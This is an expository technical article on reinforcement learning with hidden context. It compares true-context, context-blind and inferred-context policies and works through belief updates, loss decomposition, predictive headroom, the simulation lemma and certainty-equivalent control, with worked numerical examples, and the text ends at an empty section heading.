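# Acting on an inferred context instead of the true one: how policies and value functions generalise and fail when the inference is wrong

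## Hidden context and the policies being compared

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The best action often depends on a fact the agent cannot observe. A walking robot needs one gait on concrete and another on ice, but it may have no sensor for friction. A website should show different pages to a teenager and a pensioner, but the visitor may not be logged in. Such a fact is called the context, a variable that changes how the world responds to actions or which outcomes earn reward. The agent can estimate the context from recent experience and act on the estimate. How well that works depends on how often the estimate is wrong and what the agent does when it is.

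In *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a controller for the A1, a four-legged robot weighing about 12 kilograms. They trained it entirely in simulation, where the programmer sets the friction and can read its value at any time. The real robot then had to cross sand, mud and an oil-covered plastic sheet without that reading.

### States, actions and a variable that nobody can see

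The state s describes the situation at one moment. For the A1 it is thirty numbers: the angles and speeds of twelve joints, the roll and pitch of the body, and which of the four feet touch the ground. The action a is what the agent does next. The A1's action is to set a target angle for each joint, which it does a hundred times a second. A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state.

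Every action brings a reward r, which is just a number. Kumar and colleagues rewarded forward speed up to 0.35 metres per second and subtracted penalties for jerky motion, wasted work and slipping feet. The return adds up the rewards of one episode, meaning one run from start to finish, and usually shrinks the later ones by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

J(π) is the expected return of policy π, and the goal of training is to maximise it. A value function V(s) gives the expected return from state s onwards under a given policy. Q(s, a) gives the expected return when the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. Many training methods learn a value function alongside the policy and use it to identify which actions turned out better than expected.

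Together these pieces form a Markov decision process, provided that the current state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next. Hidden friction violates this condition because, with the same joint angles and the same command, the robot steps forward on concrete but slides on oil.

*Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) defines a contextual Markov decision process as a family of ordinary decision processes that share their states and actions. The context c picks out one member and sets its transition probabilities Pᶜ(s′ | s, a), where s′ is the next state, and its rewards rᶜ(s, a). It may also set where episodes begin. The paper's motivating example is a content website whose visitors behave differently by age, gender, location and device. *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues, 2026)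 uses nearly the same definition, with c drawn at random at the start of an episode and held fixed until the end.

Holding c fixed is a simplification, since a robot's context can change during an episode. Kumar and colleagues resampled the physical parameters during training with probability 0.004 at each step. At a hundred steps a second, that means a new floor or load every two and a half seconds on average. *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* (2022) describes versions of the model in which the context changes within an episode, either by itself or in response to the agent's actions.

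When the agent can observe c, it treats c as another input. When it cannot, the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the full state is the pair (s, c) and the agent sees only s. POMDPs are hard to solve in general. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, pointed to two features that make the fixed-context case easier. The problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process once c is known, and c does not change during the task, so the agent has only one thing to find out.

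Control engineers studied machines with unknown parameters, under the name of adaptive control, long before Doshi-Velez and Konidaris and then Hallak and colleagues brought hidden parameters into reinforcement learning. In *Preparing for the Unknown*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2017) joined a neural-network policy to a second network that estimates the parameters as the robot moves, which they called online system identification. Researchers have not settled on common terms. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021), in *RL for Latent MDPs*, list five earlier names for essentially one model. *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (2016) uses "context" for the observation that the agent does see, which is nearly the opposite of the hidden context discussed here.

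### What each policy receives

A true-context policy, π(a | s, c), receives the true value of the context, c. Papers often call it the oracle or the expert. It can run in a simulator, where c is set in a configuration file, but usually not in the real world.

A context-blind policy, π(a | s), trains across many contexts but receives neither the context nor any history, so it has to learn behaviour that works tolerably in all of them. "Blind" is a slight overstatement, because the state itself can carry evidence about the context. In Smirnov and colleagues' example of a grid world with a hidden wind, an agent crossing open ground drifts downwind, so its position gives some evidence about the wind.

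An inferred-context policy, π(a | s, ĉ), receives an estimate ĉ in place of the true context c. A model called the estimator computes ĉ from a history of observations and actions. On the A1, the estimator reads the last fifty states and actions, which cover half a second of walking, and updates ĉ ten times a second. It can infer the context because the robot's joints do not move exactly as commanded, and the discrepancy depends on friction, load and motor strength. On the oily sheet, two of the eight numbers in ĉ shifted when the robot began to slip and stayed shifted while the surface was slippery. The robot got across in 90% of runs.

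One can train a policy of this kind on estimates from the start, errors included, or train it on the true context and then feed it ĉ instead. The second is a plug-in policy. Yu and colleagues built one, as did Kumar and colleagues, whose policy receives a learned eight-number summary of the physical parameters instead of the parameters themselves. The plug-in approach is convenient because the policy and the estimator can be trained separately, but it deploys a policy that was never trained on wrong inputs.

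Kumar and colleagues compared most of these policies in simulation tests of the A1 controller, running 3,000 episodes for each. The true-context policy succeeded in 76.2% of episodes, the plug-in policy in 73.5% and the context-blind policy in 62.4%. (The context-blind policy still received its own previous action, so it had a little history.) When they switched off the plug-in policy's estimator, its success rate fell to 52.1%. It had learned to rely on the context, and without it did worse than the context-blind policy.

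### From a single guess to a belief

An estimator can output one value, or it can output a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible contexts given what the agent has seen so far. When there is a finite list of contexts and the transition and reward probabilities of each are known, Bayes' rule gives the belief exactly. Kwon and colleagues write the update as follows, with b(c) for the current probability of context c and Rᶜ(r | s, a) for the probability of reward r in that context:

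new b(c) = b(c) · Pᶜ(s′ | s, a) · Rᶜ(r | s, a) ÷ (the same product summed over all contexts)

Each context becomes more or less probable according to how well it predicted the latest observation. Suppose a floor has a 0.9 probability of being dry and a 0.1 probability of being oily, a foot slips on 5% of steps when the floor is dry and 60% when it is oily, and the reward carries no further information. After one slip, multiplying each context's prior probability by its slip rate gives 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 for dry and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for oily, so the probability of oil rises to 0.06 ÷ 0.105, or about 0.57. A second slip raises it to 0.94. An estimator that reports only the most likely context would output "oily" after each slip, so the policy would receive the same estimate whether oil was slightly more likely than not or almost certain.

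*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) explains that an optimal policy for a hidden context must depend either on the whole history or on a summary that keeps everything relevant, and that the belief is such a summary. The pair (s, b) can therefore serve as the state of a larger, fully observed decision process. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this process, called the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, and its optimal policy π(s, b), which balances immediate reward against information about the context. For example, a robot that stands still learns nothing about friction, so a cautious test step can be worth taking even if it lowers immediate reward.

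Computing the optimal π(s, b) exactly is intractable for all but the smallest tasks, according to *VariBAD* (2019), which trains networks to approximate it. Kwon and colleagues proved that in the worst case, an agent learning from scratch with no further assumptions needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the number of contexts to get near the best policy. Their positive results require contexts that differ enough for an agent to tell them apart.

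### Two parts of the loss

Hallak and colleagues compared their agent with an "all knowing agent" that plays the best policy for the correct context from the first step. They noted that the total shortfall against this benchmark keeps growing however much the agent has learned, because some loss is certain in every new episode until the agent has worked out which context it is in. They also mentioned another possible benchmark, the solution of the POMDP, which is the best any agent could do without being told the context c.

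Using both yardsticks splits the loss. Let J(true) be the expected return of the optimal policy given the true context, J(history) that of the best policy that sees only the history, and J(actual) that of the agent someone has built, all averaged over the contexts met in deployment. Then:

J(true) − J(actual) = ( J(true) − J(history) ) + ( J(history) − J(actual) )

The first bracket is the loss from unavoidable ambiguity. It cannot be negative, because an agent that receives c could ignore it and act on the history alone. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) gives the general result that the value with the state fully visible is an upper bound on the value with the state partly hidden. The second bracket is the avoidable error, which is how far the agent's value falls below the best achievable with the evidence it had.

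*Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (Biedenkapp, 2026) describes a toy task with two contexts and two actions, both labelled 0 and 1, that gives a reward of 1 when the action differs from the context and 0 when they match. If the task runs for ten rounds without discounting, and a fair coin sets the context once at the start, the true-context policy earns 10. An agent that sees its rewards must guess in the first round but can then infer the context from the result, so the best history-using policy earns 9.5 on average. A context-blind policy averages 5. An agent that also guesses in the first round, but whose estimator is wrong a tenth of the time after that, averages 0.5 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.6. Of the 1.4 it loses relative to the true-context policy, 0.5 comes from the unavoidable first guess and 0.9 from estimator errors.

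If the rewards are hidden until the game is over, the history carries no information about the context and J(history) drops to 5. The context-blind policy still earns 5, so its gap to J(history) shrinks from 4.5 to 0. A low score relative to the true-context policy is therefore weak evidence of a bad agent.

This split is hard to apply because researchers can seldom compute J(history) and often can't compute J(true) either. They usually have a true-context policy that they trained themselves, but the decomposition holds only for optimal policies. Kumar and colleagues call their expert an upper bound, and Yu and colleagues more carefully call theirs an informal one. Yu and colleagues then found that outside the training range the policy did better with estimated parameters than with the true ones. Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual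 RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, report that an agent with inferred context beat a standard design with the true context by 11.5% on average, on contexts held out from training. These results are consistent with the decomposition because the trained oracles were not optimal. The 2.7-point gap between the A1's expert and its plug-in policy is also a difference between two trained networks, so we can't tell from it how much was due to ambiguity.

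In *Contextualize Me*, Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) suggest training a separate specialist on each context and using its return when the optimum is unknown. They caution that the specialist may fall short of the best achievable return and that the result depends on how many contexts one samples.

### Four places where things go wrong

The first bracket comes from having too little evidence, as when the website visitor leaves after three clicks or the robot has not yet stepped on the oil. *Tractable Optimality in Episodic Latent MABs* (2022), which studies recommendation-like problems with a hidden user type, shows that in long episodes an agent can come close to acting as if it knew the type. When an episode has far fewer rounds than there are possible actions, the agent cannot do this, and the best history-using policy becomes the sensible target.

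The other three belong to the second bracket. A poor estimator fails to use some of the available evidence. Benad and colleagues name three reasons for an imprecise estimate: a short window of history, randomness in the environment, and the limits of the estimating network. The window and the network are design choices, so the errors they cause are avoidable. Randomness is unavoidable, and to the extent that it blurs the evidence for every possible estimator, it belongs with the ambiguity.

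Next, the policy may not have been trained to handle imperfect estimates. The plug-in design always carries this risk. Yu and colleagues observed that a wrong estimate leads to an unsuitable action, and the resulting motion is unlike anything in the estimator's training data, so the next estimate is worse. Testing the estimator and the policy separately can miss this problem, because each can perform very well alone.

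Finally, deployment may differ from training. The resulting loss is avoidable only in a generous sense, because J(history) assumes the designer knows which contexts occur in deployment and how often, and designers rarely do. An out-of-distribution context, one outside the range or mix used in training, can degrade the estimator, the policy or both, but it doesn't always. The A1 controller was trained with loads of up to 6 kilograms, yet the real robot carried 12 kilograms, its own body weight, with a high success rate.

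## Measuring whether the hidden context matters

An estimator takes work to build and adds a new way to fail, so it makes sense to check first whether inferring the context would help. Even an accurate friction estimate won't help a robot choose its gait if the same gait is best on every floor.

### When one policy cannot serve two contexts

In an example from Benjamins and colleagues, action 0 leads to a state worth 10 in one context and a state worth 1 in another. A policy that sees only the state has to behave the same way in both. If action 1 does the reverse and the contexts are equally likely, a policy that sees the true context can earn 10, while every policy that sees only the state averages 5.5.

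They show that for any two contexts, either a single policy is optimal in both or there is a conflict state, which the agent can reach in both contexts and where the best action differs. They prove this by trying to build the shared policy state by state. If the agent can reach a state in only one context, the policy takes the best action for that context. If it can reach the state in both and one action is best in both, the policy takes that action. This fails only at a conflict state. An optimal policy is therefore guaranteed to exist only if the policy receives the context. They add that a context-blind policy can do arbitrarily poorly in problems designed to show this. In the example, changing the 10 to 1,000 makes the loss about a hundred times larger.

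Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies*, work out how bad it gets in one family of problems. The context is the location of a goal, and the agent earns 1 on arrival. A context-blind agent doesn't know which of N possible goals is the real one, so it has to visit them in turn. If the goals are far apart, with at least d steps between any two, and the agent starts in the middle, a deterministic context-blind policy gets at most this share of the optimal value:

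(1/N) × (1 − γᴺᵈ) ÷ (1 − γᵈ)

With four goals spaced 100 steps apart and γ = 0.99, an agent that isn't told the goal can keep at most 39% of the optimal value, and this limit falls towards 25% as the goals move apart. If the goals overlap, the agent can go straight to the area they share and keep at least γᵏ of the optimal value, where k is a goal's radius in steps. For k = 5 that is 95%, however many goals there are.

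There is an exception when the observations already reveal the context. If a robot's camera shows the ice, "on ice" and "on concrete" are different states and no conflict arises. Benjamins and colleagues do not consider this a reliable way to avoid conflicts. The theorem also does not establish how often an agent meets a conflict state or how much a wrong action there reduces the return, so both have to be measured.

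### Predictive headroom

Smirnov and colleagues measure how much the context would add to a prediction of the next state, and call this quantity predictive headroom. It is the mutual information between the context and the next state, given the current state and action:

I(c; s′ | s, a) = average of [ log Pᶜ(s′ | s, a) − log P̄(s′ | s, a) ]

Pᶜ is the prediction made knowing the context. P̄ is the best prediction without it, an average of the predictions for all contexts, weighted by how probable each context is given the current state and action. Headroom is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Suppose a hidden wind always pushes the agent one cell in the same direction, either left or right, and both directions are equally likely. Without knowing the direction, the best prediction gives each outcome a probability of one half. Knowing it makes the outcome certain, so the headroom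 is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. If the agent's position already reveals the direction, the headroom is zero.

The main test is the windy grid world, an empty six-by-six grid enclosed by walls. Each episode has a hidden horizontal wind and a hidden vertical wind, each with a strength between −1 and 1. A horizontal wind of 0.6 pushes the agent one cell to the right with probability 0.6 after each action, unless a wall blocks it.

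Headroom can be low here for two reasons. Different winds may have the same effect where the agent stands: against the right-hand wall, a weak and a strong rightward wind both do nothing. Or the agent's position may already be evidence of the wind that blew it there. Smirnov and colleagues separate the two by computing three numbers:

- The fixed version gives equal weight to all 1,008 combinations of position, direction and action, and treats every wind as equally likely.
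- The matched version weights each combination by how often the agent visits it, and still treats every wind as equally likely.
- The visited version also weights each wind by how often the agent reaches that combination under it. This is the headroom itself.

They ran 5,000 episodes of random actions in this world and in two others. In Resistance, the same grid without wind, each action fails with a hidden probability between 0 and 0.9 and leaves the agent where it was. In Attractor, one of four hidden corners pulls on a drifting point mass.

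| Environment | Fixed | Matched | Visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.871 | 0.620 | 0.077 |
| Resistance | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Attractor | 1.006 | 1.006 | 0.109 |

In Wind, counting only the places the agent goes lowers the fixed figure by 29%, and accounting for which winds bring it there removes 88% of the rest. The wind has a large effect on movement, but the agent's position already mostly reveals which wind is blowing. In Resistance, all the figures are low because the failure rate changes any single prediction only a little. In Attractor, the first two figures are identical because, away from the edges, switching corners shifts the next position by the same amount wherever the mass is. The visited figure is only about 11% of that because position and velocity show which way the mass has been pulled.

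So the three worlds have similarly low headroom for different reasons, and a stronger wind would not necessarily raise it. As a further check, Smirnov and colleagues moved the agent to a random cell every ten steps without changing the wind. This raised headroom in Wind from 0.078 to 0.411, and resetting every two steps raised it to 0.723. In Attractor, resetting position and velocity every ten steps raised headroom from 0.112 to 0.473. Resetting position alone raised it only to 0.143, because the velocity still carried evidence of the pull.

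This is good evidence that the state accumulates information about the context, but the resets also change which places the agent visits, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Unequal episode lengths are another complication, because winds with longer episodes supply more of the data and are easier to guess without looking at the state. This problem doesn't arise in Attractor, where every episode lasts 50 steps.

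The method has limits for anyone building an agent. All three worlds are synthetic, with known transition probabilities, and the agent acted at random. A trained policy visits different states, so its headroom has to be measured on its own data. The measure also covers only one step. A hidden failure rate barely changes a single prediction, but an agent could estimate it to within about five percentage points from a hundred attempted moves. Smirnov and colleagues trained no policies and measured no returns, so their results can't show whether knowing the context would increase an agent's returns.

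### Predictive value and decision value

Resistance is an example of a context that affects what happens but not what the agent should do. The agent starts in the top-left corner, facing right, and the goal is in the bottom-right corner. A failed action uses up a step and changes nothing else, so the shortest route is best whether actions fail 10% or 80% of the time. An agent that knew the exact failure rate would behave just like one that didn't.

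In Wind, the best action does depend on the context. A full-strength wind to the right will carry the agent across the grid, so the agent should move down at once. If the wind blows down, the agent should move right. The starting square is therefore a conflict state. Yet the two worlds have similar visited headroom, 0.077 and 0.055, so a designer could not tell from headroom alone which of them needs an estimator.

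Decision value is the improvement in expected return that comes from choosing with the information instead of without it. *Revelation Control* (2026) gives a general definition. For a single decision in state s, writing Qᶜ(s, a) for the expected return of action a in context c, it becomes:

value of knowing c = E[ maxₐ Qᶜ(s, a) ] − maxₐ E[ Qᶜ(s, a) ]

The first term chooses the best action for each context before averaging over contexts, while the second averages over contexts before choosing a single action. The value is 10 − 5.5 = 4.5 in the two-action example and zero in Resistance. The paper proves that extra information has positive value exactly when no policy without it is optimal. This condition generalises the conflict state.

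A value function may need a context that the policy can ignore, because a context can change the values of actions without changing which action is chosen. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) describes an older distinction, due to Li and colleagues, between state simplifications that preserve transitions and rewards, those that preserve the value of every action, and those that preserve only the chosen action. In Resistance, the failure rate changes both the transitions and the values, since more failures delay arrival, but it does not change the chosen action.

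Predictive information does limit decision value in one narrow case. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) gives a bound for decisions whose loss lies between 0 and L and depends on some unknown quantity. An observation that carries I nats about that quantity can lower the expected loss by at most L × √(I/2). Mutual information is symmetric, so headroom is also the average information one more transition would give an agent about the context, beyond what its state already shows. With headroom of 0.077 nats, observing one more transition before a final decision could lower the expected loss by at most about 20% of L. The bound does not cover a long history or being told the context outright. It is also only an upper limit, so an observation can carry plenty of information without improving the decision.

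The context can still matter when headroom is zero. If it changes only the rewards, as when a goal moves, knowing it doesn't help predict the next state, but the best action may depend on it entirely. Smirnov and colleagues assume rewards stay the same across contexts.

### The return gap

The direct way to measure decision value is to train one policy with the true context and one without, then compare their returns. Benad and colleagues did this on simulated control tasks, with returns scaled roughly from 0 to 1. On tasks where they judged that one policy could serve every context, such as those varying friction or gravity, both policies scored 0.71. On the others, most of which reversed or swapped the agent's controls, the true-context policy scored 0.74 and the context-blind policy 0.41. This contrast is a little circular, because they sorted the tasks partly by how well context-blind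 policies did on them. But there is a separate reason to expect it when controls are reversed, because the same command pushes forwards in one context and backwards in the other, so a context-blind policy that moves the agent forwards in the first tends to move it backwards in the second.

The range of contexts matters as much as which variable is hidden. Beukman and colleagues trained agents to hold a quantity near zero, where a coefficient set how strongly, and in which direction, each action moved it. When all the coefficients were positive, the agent that wasn't told the coefficient did slightly worse than the agents that were. When some were negative, it failed completely. A designer who measures this gap over a narrower range than the agent will meet in deployment could wrongly conclude that hiding the context is harmless.

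Average scores can hide part of the gap. Benjamins and colleagues tested agents on CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, with 64 different pole lengths. They compared a single agent that could not see the length with a specialist for each length. The single agent scored at least 30 points lower on average, which they did not consider a huge drop, but it finished around 40% fewer episodes. This comparison does not isolate the effect of hiding the length, because the single agent also had to learn 64 tasks at once. A true-context policy trained on the same mix of tasks is a better baseline.

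Agents with and without the context can also reach similar final performance but need different amounts of training. In Beukman and colleagues' version of CartPole, the context-blind agent eventually generalised about as well as the agents given the context. But it needed more than 600,000 training steps to pass an average reward of 400, while most of the others needed fewer than 100,000.

Other differences between the agents can distort the result. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calls an environment memory-improvable if agents with more information about the state do better than agents with less, other factors being roughly equal. Those other factors are hard to keep equal. On several of the paper's simulated robot tasks, a network with memory that saw only part of the state beat a memoryless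 network that saw all of it. Changing the width of the network or the number of simulations running in parallel also changed the scores.

### Measuring both and deciding

A designer can start by logging transitions across the contexts expected in deployment and labelling each with its true context. The actions should come from a policy like the one the agent will use. The three versions of headroom then show whether the contexts differ at all, whether they differ in the states the agent visits, and whether the state already reveals the context. If the simulator's transition probabilities aren't available, the designer can use a learned model instead, but its errors will affect the result.

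The next step is to train a true-context policy and a context-blind policy with the same algorithm, network size and amount of data, over several random seeds, and compare their performance in each context. If both are close to the best of their kind, the gap between them is the most that any context estimator could add. Kumar and colleagues' plug-in policy recovered about 80% of this gap in simulation. Often no estimator can recover all of it. In Tao and colleagues' version of Battleship, for example, an agent with the full state sees where the ships are, and an agent that only remembers its earlier shots cannot do as well.

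If the gap is small and both policies have trained well, the context-blind policy is the sensible choice, even if the headroom is high. The best case for an estimator is a large gap and high visited headroom, because the context matters and each transition provides evidence about it.

A large gap with low headroom needs more investigation. The context may act through the rewards, the evidence may build up slowly over many steps, or the states that matter may be rare in the data. Or the current state may already reveal the context, but the context-blind policy hasn't learned to use it, in which case more training may cost less than building an estimator. Training a policy with memory helps to tell these cases apart, and is one of several further comparisons that a full test needs. If memory doesn't improve performance even after careful training, the history may not contain the evidence, and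 the money is better spent on a sensor.

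## Working out what a wrong estimate costs

A context estimator can improve performance by at most the gap between a policy that knows the true context and one that doesn't use context, but it can reduce performance by more than that. In the following invented example, a robot with a sensor that is right four times out of five does worse than a robot with no sensor.

A floor is dry or wet with equal probability, and the robot must choose one gait for the whole crossing.

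| Gait | Reward on dry floor | Reward on wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | −30 |
| Slow | 4 | 4 |

The true-context policy walks fast on dry floors and slowly on wet ones, and averages 7. The context-blind policy has to use the same gait on both. It walks slowly and averages 4, because walking fast would average −10. A plug-in policy uses a sensor that is right 80% of the time on either floor, and acts on every reading as if it were true. It averages 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 on dry floors and 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−30) = −2.8 on wet ones. Its overall average is 3, one less than the context-blind policy's.

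Let p be the probability that the floor is wet. The fast gait earns 10(1 − p) − 30p = 10 − 40p on average, which beats 4 only if p is below 0.15. Since the two floors are equally common and the sensor is equally reliable on both, p after a "dry" reading equals the sensor's error rate. The fast gait is therefore the better choice after a "dry" reading only if the error rate is below 15%. With an error rate of 10%, the plug-in policy earns 5, the most any policy can earn with that sensor. With an error rate of 20%, the best policy ignores the sensor and earns 4. The plug-in policy then earns 4 points less than the true-context policy, with 3 points lost to unavoidable ambiguity and 1 to avoidable error.

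The two kinds of mistake have very different prices. Taking a wet floor for dry costs 34, and taking a dry floor for wet costs 6. The average loss adds up the price of each mistake, weighted by how often it happens:

average loss = sum over c and ĉ of P(c, ĉ) × [return of the right policy in c − return in c of the policy meant for ĉ]

For the 80% sensor this is 0.1 × 34 + 0.1 × 6 = 4. A sensor that misses 5% of wet floors but raises a false alarm on 35% of dry ones is also right 80% of the time, yet the plug-in policy would average 5.1 with it. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how useful an estimator is. A designer with a simulator can find the loss from each wrong estimate by running the policy for each context in all the others, if there are few contexts and the estimate stays fixed for the episode.

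### A worst-case bound

When there are too many contexts to test every mistake, a general bound still applies. Suppose the agent uses the wrong context throughout a task whose rewards lie between 0 and Rₘₐₓ. Let eᵣ be the largest resulting error in any expected reward, and let eₚ be the largest resulting error in the next-state probabilities, measured by the L1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences over all possible next states). For example, if a foot slips with probability 0.30 and the wrong context gives 0.25, the L1 distance is 0.10, because "slip" gets 0.05 too little and "no slip" gets 0.05 too much. Half the L1 distance is the amount of probability assigned to the wrong next states.

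Let D be the largest error, over all states, in the value of some fixed policy. The first reward contributes at most eᵣ. Misplaced probability contributes at most γ × (eₚ/2) × Rₘₐₓ/(1 − γ), because no two states can differ in value by more than Rₘₐₓ/(1 − γ). From the next state onwards the same errors arise again, one step later, which contributes at most γD. So D ≤ eᵣ + γeₚRₘₐₓ/(2(1 − γ)) + γD, and solving for D gives:

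D ≤ eᵣ/(1 − γ) + γeₚRₘₐₓ/(2(1 − γ)²)

This result is known as the simulation lemma. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) states it for rewards between 0 and 1 and explains why a policy optimised for the wrong model loses at most twice as much. Using the wrong context can underestimate the best policy's value by up to D and overestimate the plug-in policy's value by up to D. The plug-in policy looks at least as good as any other under the wrong context, so its true value is at most 2D below the best policy's.

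The bound is often too loose to be useful. If γ = 0.99, Rₘₐₓ = 1, eᵣ = 0 and eₚ = 0.01, only half a percent of the probability is misplaced at each step. The bound on D is then 49.5 and the bound on the loss is 99, while the highest possible return is 100.

Some of this slack comes from the derivation. It counts another half a percent of misplaced probability at every step, and over a long task these add up to more than the whole. Lobel and Parr instead track the probability that is still in the right place, which after t steps is at least (1 − eₚ/2)ᵗ. For rewards between 0 and 1, they get:

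D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − eᵣ)/(1 − γ(1 − eₚ/2))

With the same numbers, D is at most 33.1 and the loss is at most about 66. They also prove that no tighter bound on D is possible from eᵣ, eₚ and γ alone. In their example, the agent stays in one state forever and gets a reward of 1 at every step, but the wrong model includes a 0.5% chance per step of moving permanently to a state with no reward. The true value of the first state is 100, and its value under the wrong model is 66.9.

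In that example, though, the agent has no decision to make, so an error of a third in the value does not reduce its return. An error can also be harmless when the agent does have decisions to make. In the Resistance grid world, mistaking a 10% failure rate for 15% gives eₚ = 0.1. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, both versions of the loss bound exceed the highest possible return. The actual loss is zero, because the shortest route is best at any failure rate. Both bounds also use the largest error in any state, including states the agent never visits. *Logarithmic Regret for Nonlinear Control* (2025) uses a less pessimistic measure, the average prediction error along the trajectories of a particular policy.

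The bound is more useful for showing what makes errors harmful. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the transition term by 110 but the highest possible return by only 10, so small errors in the dynamics can do the most harm in long tasks.

*Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Nakhaei, Scannell and colleagues, 2026) extends the lemma to agents that infer their task from a history of transitions. It splits the reward and transition errors into three parts each: the error from compressing the agent's observations, the learned model's error when given the true task, and the change in the model's predictions when given the inferred task instead. The three parts are added together inside the same formula. The transition term is twice as large because the paper's rewards run from −Rₘₐₓ to Rₘₐₓ. A perfect estimator would remove only the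 third part, so it helps to know which part is largest before improving the estimator. The theorem bounds the error in the value, not the loss of return, and treats the inferred task as fixed.

### When small errors cost very little

Control engineers call the plug-in approach certainty equivalence. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) traces the idea to work on dynamic programming in the 1950s and uses it as the baseline for every reinforcement-learning problem it covers, because it is usually competitive. The best-understood case is linear-quadratic control. With a single state variable x and a control u, the system is:

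next x = a·x + b·u + noise

and each step costs q·x² + r·u². When a and b are known, the best controller is u = k\*·x for some fixed number k\*. When they are unknown, they act as the hidden context, and a certainty-equivalent controller uses the k that would be best for the estimates of a and b.

Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, proved that if the estimates are off by at most ε, and ε is small enough, the extra cost is at most a constant times ε². Halving the error then cuts the bound to a quarter. The reason is visible in an exact formula for the extra cost of any controller k that keeps the system stable, written here for one state variable:

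extra cost = V(k) × (r + b²P) × (k − k\*)²

V(k) is the long-run variance of the state under controller k, and P is a positive number that depends only on the true system and the costs. A small error in the estimates shifts k roughly in proportion, and the cost depends on the square of that shift. However, V(k) is the noise variance divided by 1 − (a + bk)², so it grows without limit as a + bk approaches 1. Beyond that point, the state grows without limit and the cost is infinite.

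Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, give an example in which this happens quickly. The true a is 1.05, b is 1, q is 1 and r is 1,000. If the estimate of a is 1.01, the certainty-equivalent controller is k = −0.0424. By the estimate, the state should shrink by about 3% per step, since 1.01 − 0.0424 = 0.968. In reality it grows by 0.8% per step, since 1.05 − 0.0424 = 1.008. Solving the same example for other estimates shows how the cost rises:

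| Estimate of a (true value 1.05) | Extra cost over the optimum |
|---|---|
| 1.045 | 0.8% |
| 1.04 | 3.9% |
| 1.03 | 26% |
| 1.02 | 193% |
| 1.01 | infinite |

When the error is small, doubling it multiplies the extra cost by about five, close to the factor of four expected if the extra cost grew with the square of the error. For larger errors, the extra cost grows much faster. The direction of the error also matters. An estimate of 1.09, which is 0.04 too high, adds only 21% to the cost, whereas an estimate that is 0.04 too low makes the system unstable.

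A designer who knows roughly how large the error could be can allow for it with robust control, which picks the controller with the best worst-case performance over all plausible parameters. In Fujinami and colleagues' example, a controller designed for the largest plausible a keeps the system stable for every a between 0.3 and 1.8. But robust control is more cautious than it needs to be once the estimates are good. Mania and colleagues compared their result with an earlier robust method whose bound on the extra cost shrinks only in proportion to ε, but which tolerates much larger errors.

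Fujinami and colleagues also tested a compromise, domain randomisation, which picks the controller with the lowest average cost over the plausible parameters. On a system with three state variables, domain randomisation and robust control both needed fewer experiments than certainty equivalence to achieve stability. As data accumulated, domain randomisation came to perform as well as certainty equivalence, while robust control remained worse. Fujinami and colleagues proved that domain randomisation matches certainty equivalence when data is plentiful, but its advantage when data is scarce has so far been shown only in experiments.

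### Smooth problems and cliffs

The square law holds because the loss is flat around its minimum. If the best walking speed is 1 metre per second and the loss is proportional to the squared distance from that speed, the loss at 1.1 metres per second is a hundredth of the loss at 2. Any smooth problem with an interior optimum behaves this way when the errors are small.

Now suppose the robot gains reward in proportion to its speed but falls if it goes faster than the floor's grip allows. The best speed is right at the limit. A robot that runs at its estimated limit loses 1% of its speed if the estimate is 1% too low, but falls if the estimate is 1% too high. It should therefore leave a margin that depends on how uncertain the estimate is. A plug-in policy can't do this because it receives only the estimate.

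*Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) shows precisely how smoothness limits the loss in a much wider class of problems. If costs and dynamics change at most in proportion to changes in the hidden state, the loss is at most proportional to the expected distance between the estimated and true states, in the worst history. The constant of proportionality depends on how steeply the value function changes with the state. Near a cliff, the value function is very steep, so the guarantee is very weak. The bound is linear in the error rather than quadratic because it relies on weaker assumptions than linear-quadratic control does.

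*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) shows that an agent choosing between a few separate options still picks the best one if every estimated value is within ε of the true value and the best option beats the second best by more than 2ε. If the gap is smaller, the agent may pick wrongly, but it loses at most 2ε. A threshold in the choice is therefore not harmful in itself. On the invented floor, when the probability of a wet floor is close to 15%, the two gaits are worth almost the same, so the agent loses little by confusing them. The damage comes from treating a 20% risk as zero, which overrates the fast gait by 8 points, and an agent that acts on a belief can avoid this.

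### When the prior is wrong

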